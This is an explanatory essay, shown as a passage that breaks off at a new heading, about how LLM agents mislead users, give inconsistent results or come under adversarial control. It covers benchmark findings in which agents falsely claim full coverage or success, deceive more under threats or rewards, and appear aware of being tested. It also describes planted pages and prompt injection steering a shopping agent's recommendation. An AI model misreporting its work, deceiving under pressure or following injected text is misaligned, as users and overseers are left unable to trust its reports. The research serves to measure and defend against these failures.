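# Misleading, inconsistent and adversarially controlled information from LLM agents

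## What agents report, and three ways the information can fail

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, works towards a goal in steps. It calls tools, such as a web search, a file reader or a database, and then reports to the person who made the request. People use agents to write and review code, survey research literature, compare products and do office work. Often they want only the report, and they act on it without redoing the work behind it.

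The information in that report can fail in three ways. The agent may mislead the user about what it did or what is true. It may give a different result when someone repeats the request. Or an outsider may control what it reports.

A buyer who wants a portable power station (a large rechargeable battery with household sockets) might ask an agent to read twenty reviews and recommend a model. The agent may claim to have read all twenty when it read only eight, recommend a different model if asked again the next day, or base its recommendation on a page that a seller planted among the reviews. These failures are hard to detect largely because the recommendation can look equally sensible in every case.

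### From request to report

The model receives the buyer's request and a description of the available tools. It breaks the task into parts (find reviews, open them, note capacity, weight and price, compare) and then writes a tool call, here a search query. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, the text the model works from at its next step. The model picks a review from the list and requests the page, and the software adds the page's text to the context too. This repeats until the model writes a final message instead of another tool call.

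*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the surrounding software the harness and treats this loop as what separates an agent from a single prompt or fixed workflow. The loop lets the system try another strategy when one fails. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describe a similar loop in which the agent takes a goal, divides it into sub-tasks, calls tools, observes the results, and repeats until the work is done. They add an important condition, that humans check the agent far less often than it acts. Some agents also evaluate their own results, ask for human confirmation when their confidence drops, and update their memory for later tasks, as in the workflow that Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*.

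The way the agent loop works makes these failures possible. The model writes the final message as it writes any other text, and the harness does not normally assemble it from a log of what happened, so nothing in the basic mechanism prevents the message from reporting twenty reviews after eight page visits. The context also holds the buyer's request alongside text from strangers' web pages, and current models, as Syed and colleagues point out, do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. The model's output is also partly random, so a second run may open different pages and reach a different result.

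In principle, a full record of the run exists. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) captures every tool call, result and message in what it calls the transcript. The buyer usually sees only the transcript's last entry, and perhaps a few status lines while the agent works.

Part of the reason is a design choice. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people building agent prototypes expected end users to prefer limited information, such as the names of actions without the plans behind them, but wanted much more detail for themselves as developers. Another reason is that transcripts are long and hard to read. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites earlier work in which showing more of the execution made an agent's behaviour harder to understand. Asking the user to confirm each step also interrupts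 the automation they wanted.

Small user studies support this. *AgentGUI* (2026) had eight people answer questions about what an agent had done during a run. They got 80% right with a standard dashboard and 93% with an interface built for the purpose. The sample is very small, but the participants made these errors even though studying the run was their whole task. *Atlas* (2026) compared a plain execution log with a view that laid the run out as a tree. Both contained the same paths that the agent had pursued, deferred or ruled out, but one participant reported being unable to see the deferred paths in the log. Giving the buyer the transcript would therefore make checking possible, but not necessarily likely.

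### Quality, reliability and trust

*Position* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on why agents have not spread further among ordinary users, defines the quality of an agent's output as its accuracy, usefulness and completeness. This works well enough as a definition of information quality. For the buyer, accuracy means that the stated battery capacity is right. Usefulness means that the recommendation fits the buyer's needs, so someone who has to carry the unit up a hill is not advised to buy one that weighs forty kilograms. Completeness means that the report includes the one review describing a unit that overheated.

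Robustness is whether that quality holds up when something goes wrong by accident, and security is whether it holds up when somebody intends harm. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must also resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. A shopping agent would not normally count as high-risk, but the distinction is still useful. A robust agent still delivers a sound comparison if a review site times out, or lists weight in pounds where the others use kilograms. It needs security to do the same when a seller plants a page to win the recommendation.

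Papers on agents define "reliability" differently. *Personal LLM Agents* (2024), an early survey, uses it for the agent's own mistakes and assigns wrong answers caused by deliberate outside manipulation to "integrity". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to include robustness, but measures it under natural variation and incidental faults and excludes attacks. A good reliability score in that paper is therefore no evidence of whether a determined seller could manipulate the agent.

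Reliability also differs from average accuracy. Suppose two agents each recommend a suitable power station to 80 buyers out of 100. One fails the 20 buyers who need to run medical equipment, and the other fails 20 buyers at random. Both are 80% accurate, and Rabanser and colleagues object to relying on accuracy scores because they miss this kind of difference. A shop that knew about the first agent's failures could send buyers with medical equipment to a human adviser and keep the agent for everyone else. It couldn't do the same with the second agent, because it couldn't predict which buyers the agent would fail.

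Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, go further and argue that a claim of reliability means little until somebody has specified what counts as a failure, under what operating conditions, and on what evidence. They count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure, while a system that stops or hands over to a human when its reasoning lacks support has behaved reliably. On this view, an agent that admits to opening only eight reviews does better than one that opens eight, picks the right battery and claims to have opened twenty. The false claim matters even when the battery is the right one, because the buyer does not know that it is, and the claim of twenty reviews is a large part of the reason for believing so.

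Pan and colleagues also describe how a system can fail when no single component appears to have failed on its own. For example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that has been replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. A test of the model alone could easily miss the problem.

How much people trust an agent can differ from how trustworthy it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry calls trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property. It adds that trust can be justified, in the sense of resting on good evidence, even when the trusted party does not deserve it. Pan and colleagues mention a case that fits, in which Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. A customer has decent grounds for believing an airline's own chatbot about that airline's fares.

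Philosophers mostly write about trust between persons, and many of them would call what the buyer does mere reliance, like that of an alarm clock's owner, who is disappointed but not betrayed when it breaks. Research on AI uses the word more loosely. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), trust is a human decision or disposition to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on it. That looser sense is enough here, as long as measurements of users' trust are not taken as measurements of the system's trustworthiness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that trust as users perceive it can be an inaccurate measure, because users may misjudge how trustworthy the system is. The goal is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand.

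### Telling the failures apart

What separates the three failures is the thing one has to compare the output with.

One can check whether the agent misled the buyer by comparing its report with the transcript or with the world. The transcript shows whether the agent read twenty reviews, as it said, but checking its claim that a certain model stores two kilowatt-hours requires evidence about the battery. Smyth and colleagues use this difference to separate overclaims, where the agent's own record contradicts its report of the work, from hallucinations, which are judged against the input or general knowledge. Their test for an overclaim requires no guess about intent, and it applies whether or not the delivered work is correct. Likewise, an agent "misleads" in the sense used here if its report would leave a reasonable reader with a false belief, whatever went on inside the model.

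Inconsistency is visible only when one compares an agent's answers to the same request. A buyer can see that Monday's recommendation differs from Tuesday's without knowing anything about batteries. The comparison requires that conditions stay the same. If the price of Monday's choice doubled overnight, the buyer should want a new recommendation. Even under the same conditions, a difference isn't always a fault, since two products may suit the buyer equally well.

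An agent's output is adversarially controlled when material placed by an outsider moves it toward the outsider's aim. Here, the seller wants the agent to recommend a particular product. The clearest test is to run the same request with and without the page the seller planted. That page might carry a hidden command that the agent follows as if the user had given it (a prompt injection), or it might be a persuasive fake review. The agent's report can be controlled in this way without containing a false statement. The seller's power station might even be the best one available, but the buyer would get a bad one if a worse manufacturer used the same trick.

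The failures can occur separately. An agent that reads the same outdated review on every run will be consistent but wrong, recommending the same discontinued model each time. An agent can also recommend different models on two runs after reading different pages, yet report honestly on the pages it used each time. A manipulated agent can be sincere in the limited sense that its report matches its transcript. It opened the planted page, cited it, and drew the conclusion the page supported, so comparing the report with the transcript would reveal nothing wrong.

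The three failures can also occur together and hide one another. Suppose the agent read eight pages, including the planted one, but its report claims twenty. The buyer will assume that nineteen other reviews outweighed any bad one, when there were only seven others. A planted page that ranks high in every search can also make an agent more consistent, because every run now arrives at the seller's product, and anyone who measured only consistency would record this as an improvement.

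Even with the transcript, the cause of a bad recommendation may be unclear. A page with outdated specifications and a page with deliberately false ones can produce the same recommendation by the same steps, and the transcript does not record what the page's author intended. That intent affects the remedy, because a dishonest seller, unlike an honest one, may rewrite pages to get past a filter.

### The claim about users and value

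In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Liu and colleagues treat robustness and security as part of information quality. They argue that agents that mislead, behave inconsistently or come under adversarial control reduce users' confidence and satisfaction and lower "Agentic ROI". This is their proposed measure of an agent's value, calculated as the gain in quality times the human time saved, divided by cost.

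This is plausible, but it is a position and not a finding. A later version of the paper reports a survey of 34 people who regularly use agents. Its questions covered output quality, minutes saved and ease of use, so it cannot show what happens to users whose agent has misled them, contradicted itself or fallen to an attack. For the claim to hold as stated, several things have to be true:

1. Agents fail in these ways often enough in ordinary use to matter. A failure that researchers can provoke but buyers almost never meet would not move anybody's satisfaction.
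2. The failures make the information less accurate, less useful or less complete. Two different but equally good recommendations would not.
3. Users find out, or at least come to suspect it.
4. Users who find out trust the agent less and are less satisfied with it. They might instead blame the review sites, or carry on because the alternative is to read twenty reviews themselves.
5. The agent's value to the user falls, through worse results, through extra time spent on checking, or both.

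The premise that the buyer will find out looks the most doubtful. A buyer who sees only the final message has no direct way to discover that the agent skipped twelve reviews, and an agent that claims to have read all twenty probably inspires more confidence than one that admits to reading eight. If so, buyers could lose trust in the honest agent while still trusting the misleading one.

The premise about value depends only partly on this. Liu and colleagues hold that users who trust an agent less spend longer verifying its results, which reduces the time it saves them. A failure that nobody notices adds no checking time, but it can still reduce the agent's value by leaving the buyer with a worse power station, even though the buyer remains satisfied.

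## Reports that misstate what the agent did

An agent can misstate its work in three main ways. The first is an overclaim, such as saying it read twenty reviews when its transcript shows it read eight. The second is a false success, where the agent says a task is complete but the state of the environment shows it is not. For example, it tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the shop's database has no record of one. The third is a misleading omission, which can occur even if every statement in the report is true. If the agent read only eight of the twenty reviews and doesn't mention skipping the rest, the reader may assume it read all twenty.

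These definitions compare two judgements. Let *s* be 1 if the transcript supports the conclusion that the agent completed the work, and 0 otherwise. Let *r* be 1 if the report claims completion, and 0 otherwise. The report fails when *r* is greater than *s*. An agent that reads eight of 20 reviews and admits it scores 0 on both, so it passes. The same comparison works with fractions. If the agent reads eight reviews but claims to have read all 20, *s* is 8/20 and *r* is 20/20. For a false success, *s* is based on the state of the environment instead of the transcript. For a misleading omission, *r* is based on what a reasonable reader would take the report to mean, which makes omissions harder to score.

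Judging *s* can be difficult too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, separate claims that the record contradicts from claims that go further than the record supports, which may still be true. Sometimes the record holds too little to decide whether a claim is true. Under the exact test in *ClaimReceipt* (2026), evidence is sufficient for a claim only if, whenever two runs leave the same evidence, the claim is true of both or false of both. Suppose a log stores only the names of the files an agent requested. A run in which every file opened and a run in which every request failed would leave identical logs, so the log cannot show whether the agent read anything.

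Besides hallucination, overclaiming is easy to confuse with sycophancy and strategic deception. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, but an agent can overclaim to someone who has expressed no view. Strategic deception involves a purpose. Smyth and colleagues point out that experiments on it usually give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide, while their own test of overclaiming gives it neither.

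### Reviews that skipped files

In that test, OverclaimBench (September 2026), agents review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The five scenarios are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release payments software, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next work period. The collections range from 100 to 519 files, and each fits within the context window of every proprietary model tested. The prompts contain no pressure to lie and include a request to explain how the agent scoped its review.

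Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models, eight proprietary ones in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight ones in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, leaving 1,140 runs. A program then checked which files the agent had touched, using a lenient test that counted a file if any tool result, including a search result, contained a single line found nowhere else in the collection. A language model was given the program's list of touched and untouched files and classified what the agent had told the user.

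In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of these runs it explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, so it misled the user in 80.4% of them. In the remaining 19.6%, it admitted that the review was partial.

| Model | Runs touching every file | Incomplete runs: false claim of full coverage | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: misleading in total |
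|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
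| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

Grok-4.6 seldom made false claims but usually didn't mention gaps in its work, while Opus 5 either disclosed them or made a false claim. In one proof review, Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full.

The benchmark penalises agents for how they describe their reading, whatever reading strategy they chose. Selective reading can be legitimate. An experienced engineer auditing a large codebase doesn't read every file, and searching for risky patterns may be a better use of time. The benchmark therefore counts a file as touched if it appears in a search result, never treats reading only part of a touched file as an overclaim, and credits an agent with an admission if it says it covered some files by search.

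I think this answers the objection for explicit claims, but less completely for omissions. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra touched 75 of 100 files, fully read all four that held planted defects, and never claimed to have read everything. The benchmark still counts the run as misleading because the report did not mention the other 25 files. That is defensible, since the agent was asked to explain the scope, but a sceptic could count only false claims, which occurred in 35.9% of all runs. The lenient rule also errs in the agents' favour. GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of the lines, and the run passed because it had touched every file.

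These rates come from demanding tasks and are not estimates for short, easy ones. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Missed defects and delegation

Each scenario contained between one and four planted defects, such as a configuration that switched off the response to a fraud alarm. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted that their review was partial missed the most, at 76.8%.

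Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they had not. The false claim that the review was complete therefore does not cause the misses. But a reader who believes it has no reason to ask for another pass, as they could if they knew that 113 proofs went unread.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether dividing the work would help. In 1,200 further runs, six models had to either work alone or use subagents, which are additional agents that the main agent starts to do part of the job. Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

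Although a higher share of incomplete reviews were misleading with delegation, the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 out of 600, because delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. A user is therefore less likely to receive a misleading report from an agent that delegates, but if such an agent does leave a gap, it will probably not disclose it. The incomplete reviews in the two conditions may also differ in difficulty, so the higher share does not prove that delegation made the agents less candid.

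### Claims of success that the environment contradicts

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success by comparing agents' claims with the final state of two simulated environments, tau2-bench and AppWorld. Tau2-bench is a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. In AppWorld, agents use personal apps for things like payments, email and music.

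Eight model families produced 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, of which 1,730 failed. False successes, in which the agent reported success on a task it had failed, made up between 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, and about 6% of all tau2-bench runs. On AppWorld they made up 75.8% of failures, but that figure covers only agent designs that sometimes reported failure, and only runs that ended with an explicit status. The AppWorld models, which include GPT-4o, are also old.

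False success was much rarer in the telecoms tasks, at only 3% of failures. In those tasks the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, so the customer can immediately contradict an agent's false claim. This is a plausible explanation for the low rate, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because the figure rests on 15 cases from a single domain, which differs from the others in other ways too. The labels also depend on the agent's closing message, so a run doesn't count as a false success if the customer catches a false claim halfway through and the agent corrects it. Independent checking might therefore lead agents to correct false claims without reducing how often they make them.

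Training a model to reason at length before answering didn't prevent false reports of success. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which was trained this way, had the highest rate on tau2-bench and falsely reported success in 79% of its failures. Its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked, without checking that it had.

Developers often use another language model as a judge to decide whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench to see whether they could detect false successes, which are failed runs that the agent reported as successful. On a score where guessing gives 0.5 and perfectly separating false successes from real ones gives 1, no judge scored higher than 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges appeared to take confident closing language ("your refund has been processed") as evidence that the work was done. They rated false successes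 as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, although the agent had failed in both.

The judges did no better on AppWorld, where they saw only a list of tool calls, so confident wording cannot be the whole explanation. They seemed to treat a long list as a sign of success, even if the agent had looked things up without changing anything. All five judges are now dated, and Yang and colleagues get much better results from a newer model that checks each claim against the record.

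### Reports from everyday coding work

Benchmarks don't show how often agents misreport their work in practice. Yang and colleagues sampled one work report per session from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

"Unfaithful" covers problems such as overstated success, wrong counts, work credited to the wrong version of a program, and guesses about a bug's cause that are stated as fact. Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, and found that 69.3% overstated success. This share may be too high because users are more likely to notice a fix that doesn't work than a wrong number, but the 37% figure does not depend on what users notice.

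Most of these reports described real work. In one case, an agent merged the requested changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the requested update never arrived. In another, the agent announced that production was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. The tests and the health check were real, but they didn't show that the agent had delivered what the user asked for.

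### Pressure, incentives and the newest models

OverclaimBench excludes pressure by design. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) measures the effect of pressure, using 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional scenarios. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts and tools, but one adds an inducement: a threat, a reward, weak checking, or a conflict between objectives. In one example, an editor warns that missing a deadline could mean replacement. A judge model then decides whether the agent misrepresented facts it had been given.

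The table shows deception rates without and with an inducement.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% → 45.5% | 11.1% → 27.3% | 5.5% → 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1% → 36.2% | 22.2% → 68.1% | 53.1% → 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% → 66.6% | 13.2% → 28.0% | 54.7% → 97.1% |
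| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.9% → 27.1% | 2.2% → 10.7% | 33.1% → 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1% → 78.4% | 7.2% → 43.5% | 50.5% → 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% → 80.6% | 4.3% → 21.9% | 21.7% → 99.5% |

Every model deceived more often under inducement in every kind of task. In the tool-use tasks, rewards were the most effective inducement for eight of the nine models. But adding more inducements could reduce deception. When Xu and colleagues raised the number from one to four for Opus 5, its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The model may have become more cautious because the manipulation was obvious, in which case an ordinary-looking incentive would be the greater risk.

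The two benchmarks rank models very differently. Opus 5 has the lowest misleading rate on OverclaimBench but the highest deception rate on DecepEval's long tasks without inducement. GPT-5.6 Sol shows nearly the opposite pattern, misleading in 94.9% of its incomplete file reviews but deceptive in only 1.5% of those long tasks. The benchmarks use different tasks, software and judges, so neither result refutes the other.

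Developers now report on this behaviour in their system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its GPT-5.6 card among the misaligned behaviours in the model's coding traffic. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the Claude Fable 5 card, gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% for code, down from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. A model can apparently become much more honest on one kind of summary and still overclaim on a long, tedious review.

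According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 documents similar failures from 886 real sessions of internal use. These include guesses presented as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. Progress has not been steady. Anthropic found the later Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more willing to assert falsehoods when instructed to.

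Neither benchmark covers the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still advises developers on what to do when the model stops before finishing its work, though stopping early is not the same as misreporting the work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for a related behaviour by tempting it to cheat on hard problems, and it scored 0.0%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted by Transformer, did not find such a sudden fall to nearly zero encouraging.

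Models may recognise tests, which is a reason to doubt their scores. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema cites the Mythos 5.2 card, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5. The card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, so it is hard to know how far to discount the scores.

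### Partial, literal and second-hand reports

An honest partial report passes, even when the work is poor. In one OverclaimBench run, Opus 5 missed one of three defects, but it wrote that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line, and it called the 113 unread proofs in one folder the main gap in its report. A user might well be unhappy with the review, but the report contained what they needed to decide whether to trust it.

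A literally true report can still mislead. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't put its contents into the model's context, and the model never read 85 of the modules. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs, but it had opened only 21. Both reports would pass if *r* covered only what the words strictly assert. Defining *r* by what a reader would likely conclude catches them, but makes the judgment somewhat subjective. When Smyth and colleagues had the judge classify each incomplete run eight times, all eight classifications agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap.

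Overclaiming is harder to judge when an agent delegates work. Suppose a subagent reads ten files but says it read fifty, and the main agent passes this on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Smyth and colleagues' definition doesn't quite settle who has overclaimed, because it requires evidence in the agent's own context that contradicts the claim, and the main agent may have seen only the subagent's assurance. However, their measurement pools the file reads of the main agent and all its subagents, so the final report would count as false.

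The pooled measurement is the right one for the user, who asked one system for a review and received one report. The main agent's fault is better described as an unsupported claim, since it presented another agent's statement as established fact. It could have avoided this by naming its source. In one infrastructure review, Fable 5 listed which parts it had read itself and which it had delegated, and said it had independently checked the subagent's main findings.

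Ordinary tools can introduce the same error. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), agents overclaimed in 62% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of error, when search tools worded their output misleadingly. An agent may accurately repeat that a search "found 20" documents, for example, but it overclaims if it presents 20 as the total for the whole archive. Clearer wording reduced errors about the scope of a search to 8% and errors about completeness to zero, without any change to the model. It barely reduced errors about where an identifier had come from, which agents still got wrong 94% of the time.

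### Whether intent matters

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of these misreports deception. Xu and colleagues do, defining deception as an agent misrepresenting the situation in pursuit of its objectives. Smyth and colleagues leave intent out. Advani does too, as do Yang and colleagues, and both studies compare claims with records or outcomes.

One reason to include purpose is that it helps predict when an agent will misreport. An agent that misreports because it lost track of its work should do so about equally often whoever is checking, while one that misreports because it gains from doing so should do it more when rewards are high or checks are weak. DecepEval's paired tasks fit the second pattern. False reports become more common even though the facts stay the same, which is hard to explain by incompetence alone.

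DecepEval's judge decides whether the agent misrepresented known facts, but the agent's goal has to be inferred from its behaviour. Some of DecepEval's inducements also come close to instructions. If a department requires a claims assessor to preserve the original conclusion, an agent in that role may hide contrary evidence to obey the department rather than to pursue its own aim.

Other misreports can be explained without an intent to deceive. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to check a single defective proof. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then said that it had checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected. Training that rewards the appearance of success could also produce overclaims. Anthropic found no long-horizon strategic deception when monitoring Mythos 5.1,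 but this does not rule out frequent routine overclaiming.

I think the definition that leaves out intent is better for someone relying on a report. They can apply it by checking the report against a record of what the agent did, and a buyer who believes the agent read twenty reviews is equally misinformed whether the agent lied or lost count. Intent matters more to a developer deciding what to fix. Clearer tool output may be enough for an agent that misunderstood its results, but not for one that misreports when it has something to gain.

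## False, unsupported and flattering answers, and the training that rewards them

An agent can describe its own work accurately and still mislead the user about the world. Suppose the buyer's agent did open all twenty reviews. Its report may link to a nonexistent test of the recommended power station. It may link to a real review but misstate the battery capacity given there. It may call the unit reliable in cold weather when one review found this and two others found the opposite. Or it may agree that a 500 watt-hour battery will run a fridge for a week because the buyer said so, although a fridge drawing 50 watts on average would drain it in ten hours.

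These errors take different amounts of work to catch. A program can find a dead link, but someone has to read the review to see that it gives a different capacity, and read the other reviews to see that the cold-weather claim is one-sided. Catching the fridge error takes some knowledge of batteries, which the buyer lacked.

### References that never existed

Chatbots without a search tool often used to invent references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. The paper then measures how far access to search has reduced the problem.

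They requested every web address in a system's answers. If a page failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. They did not count a link as dead if the site merely blocked the automated request.

Ten systems answered 100 research questions in English and Chinese, giving 23,269 links in total. The share of hallucinated links, meaning addresses that probably never existed, ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Deep research agents, which run many rounds of search and write long cited reports, had a higher rate as a group (10.7%) than chatbots with a search tool (4.8%). But there were only two such agents, and OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%. Gemini Deep Research also averaged 113 links per question,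 so a typical report from it would contain about 15 hallucinated links, compared with between one and two for OpenAI's agent.

Every dead link given by four of OpenAI's search models was also missing from the archive, which suggests that the models were making up plausible addresses instead of copying them from search results.

The rates also varied by subject. In a second test, three models with search answered expert questions from 32 fields, and 8.2% of their 168,021 links were dead, counting both stale and hallucinated links. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of dead links was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

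Rao and colleagues' claim that their hallucination rates are lower bounds is doubtful, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never copied counts as hallucinated once it disappears. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures show that search did not eliminate fabrication but are weaker evidence of how common it is now. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, dead links fell below 1%. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists fabricated references as a threat even though they involve no attacker, because the harm to the reader is the same.

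### Real pages that do not support the claim

A working link is weak evidence that a citation supports its claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A program extracted the citations and fetched the pages. A language model judged topic and factual support, after people had reviewed between 50 and 100 of its judgements to calibrate it.

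| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who checks the report by clicking a few links will nearly always find a live page about the right subject, but with GPT-5.4, that page supports the claim less than half the time.

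The last column doesn't measure how many claims are false, because the judge also failed a citation when the cited page didn't mention the fact or when the judge was unsure. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant to source. Both choices lower the scores, but they apply to all the models, so they don't explain why Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5 Mini.

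When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Some of these figures probably rest on few citations. For instance, Opus's scores of 98.0% and 61.2% at 50 calls match 48 and 30 out of 49. But the rate fell for both models, so an agent that has searched more does not necessarily have better support for what it writes. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts from different pages as the pages accumulate.

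Journalists found similar problems in answers about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at each broadcaster graded the answers, 2,709 in total. According to the German broadcaster DW, they did not know which assistant had written each answer. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. The most common problems were with sourcing (31% of answers), accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

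Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with below 25% for each of the other three assistants. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as evidence, attributed it to Radio France, and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

The broadcasters have an interest in the findings because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible. The answers date from May and June 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since its first round a few months earlier. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still reporting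 the study's figures in July 2026, and no newer round seems to have replaced them.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

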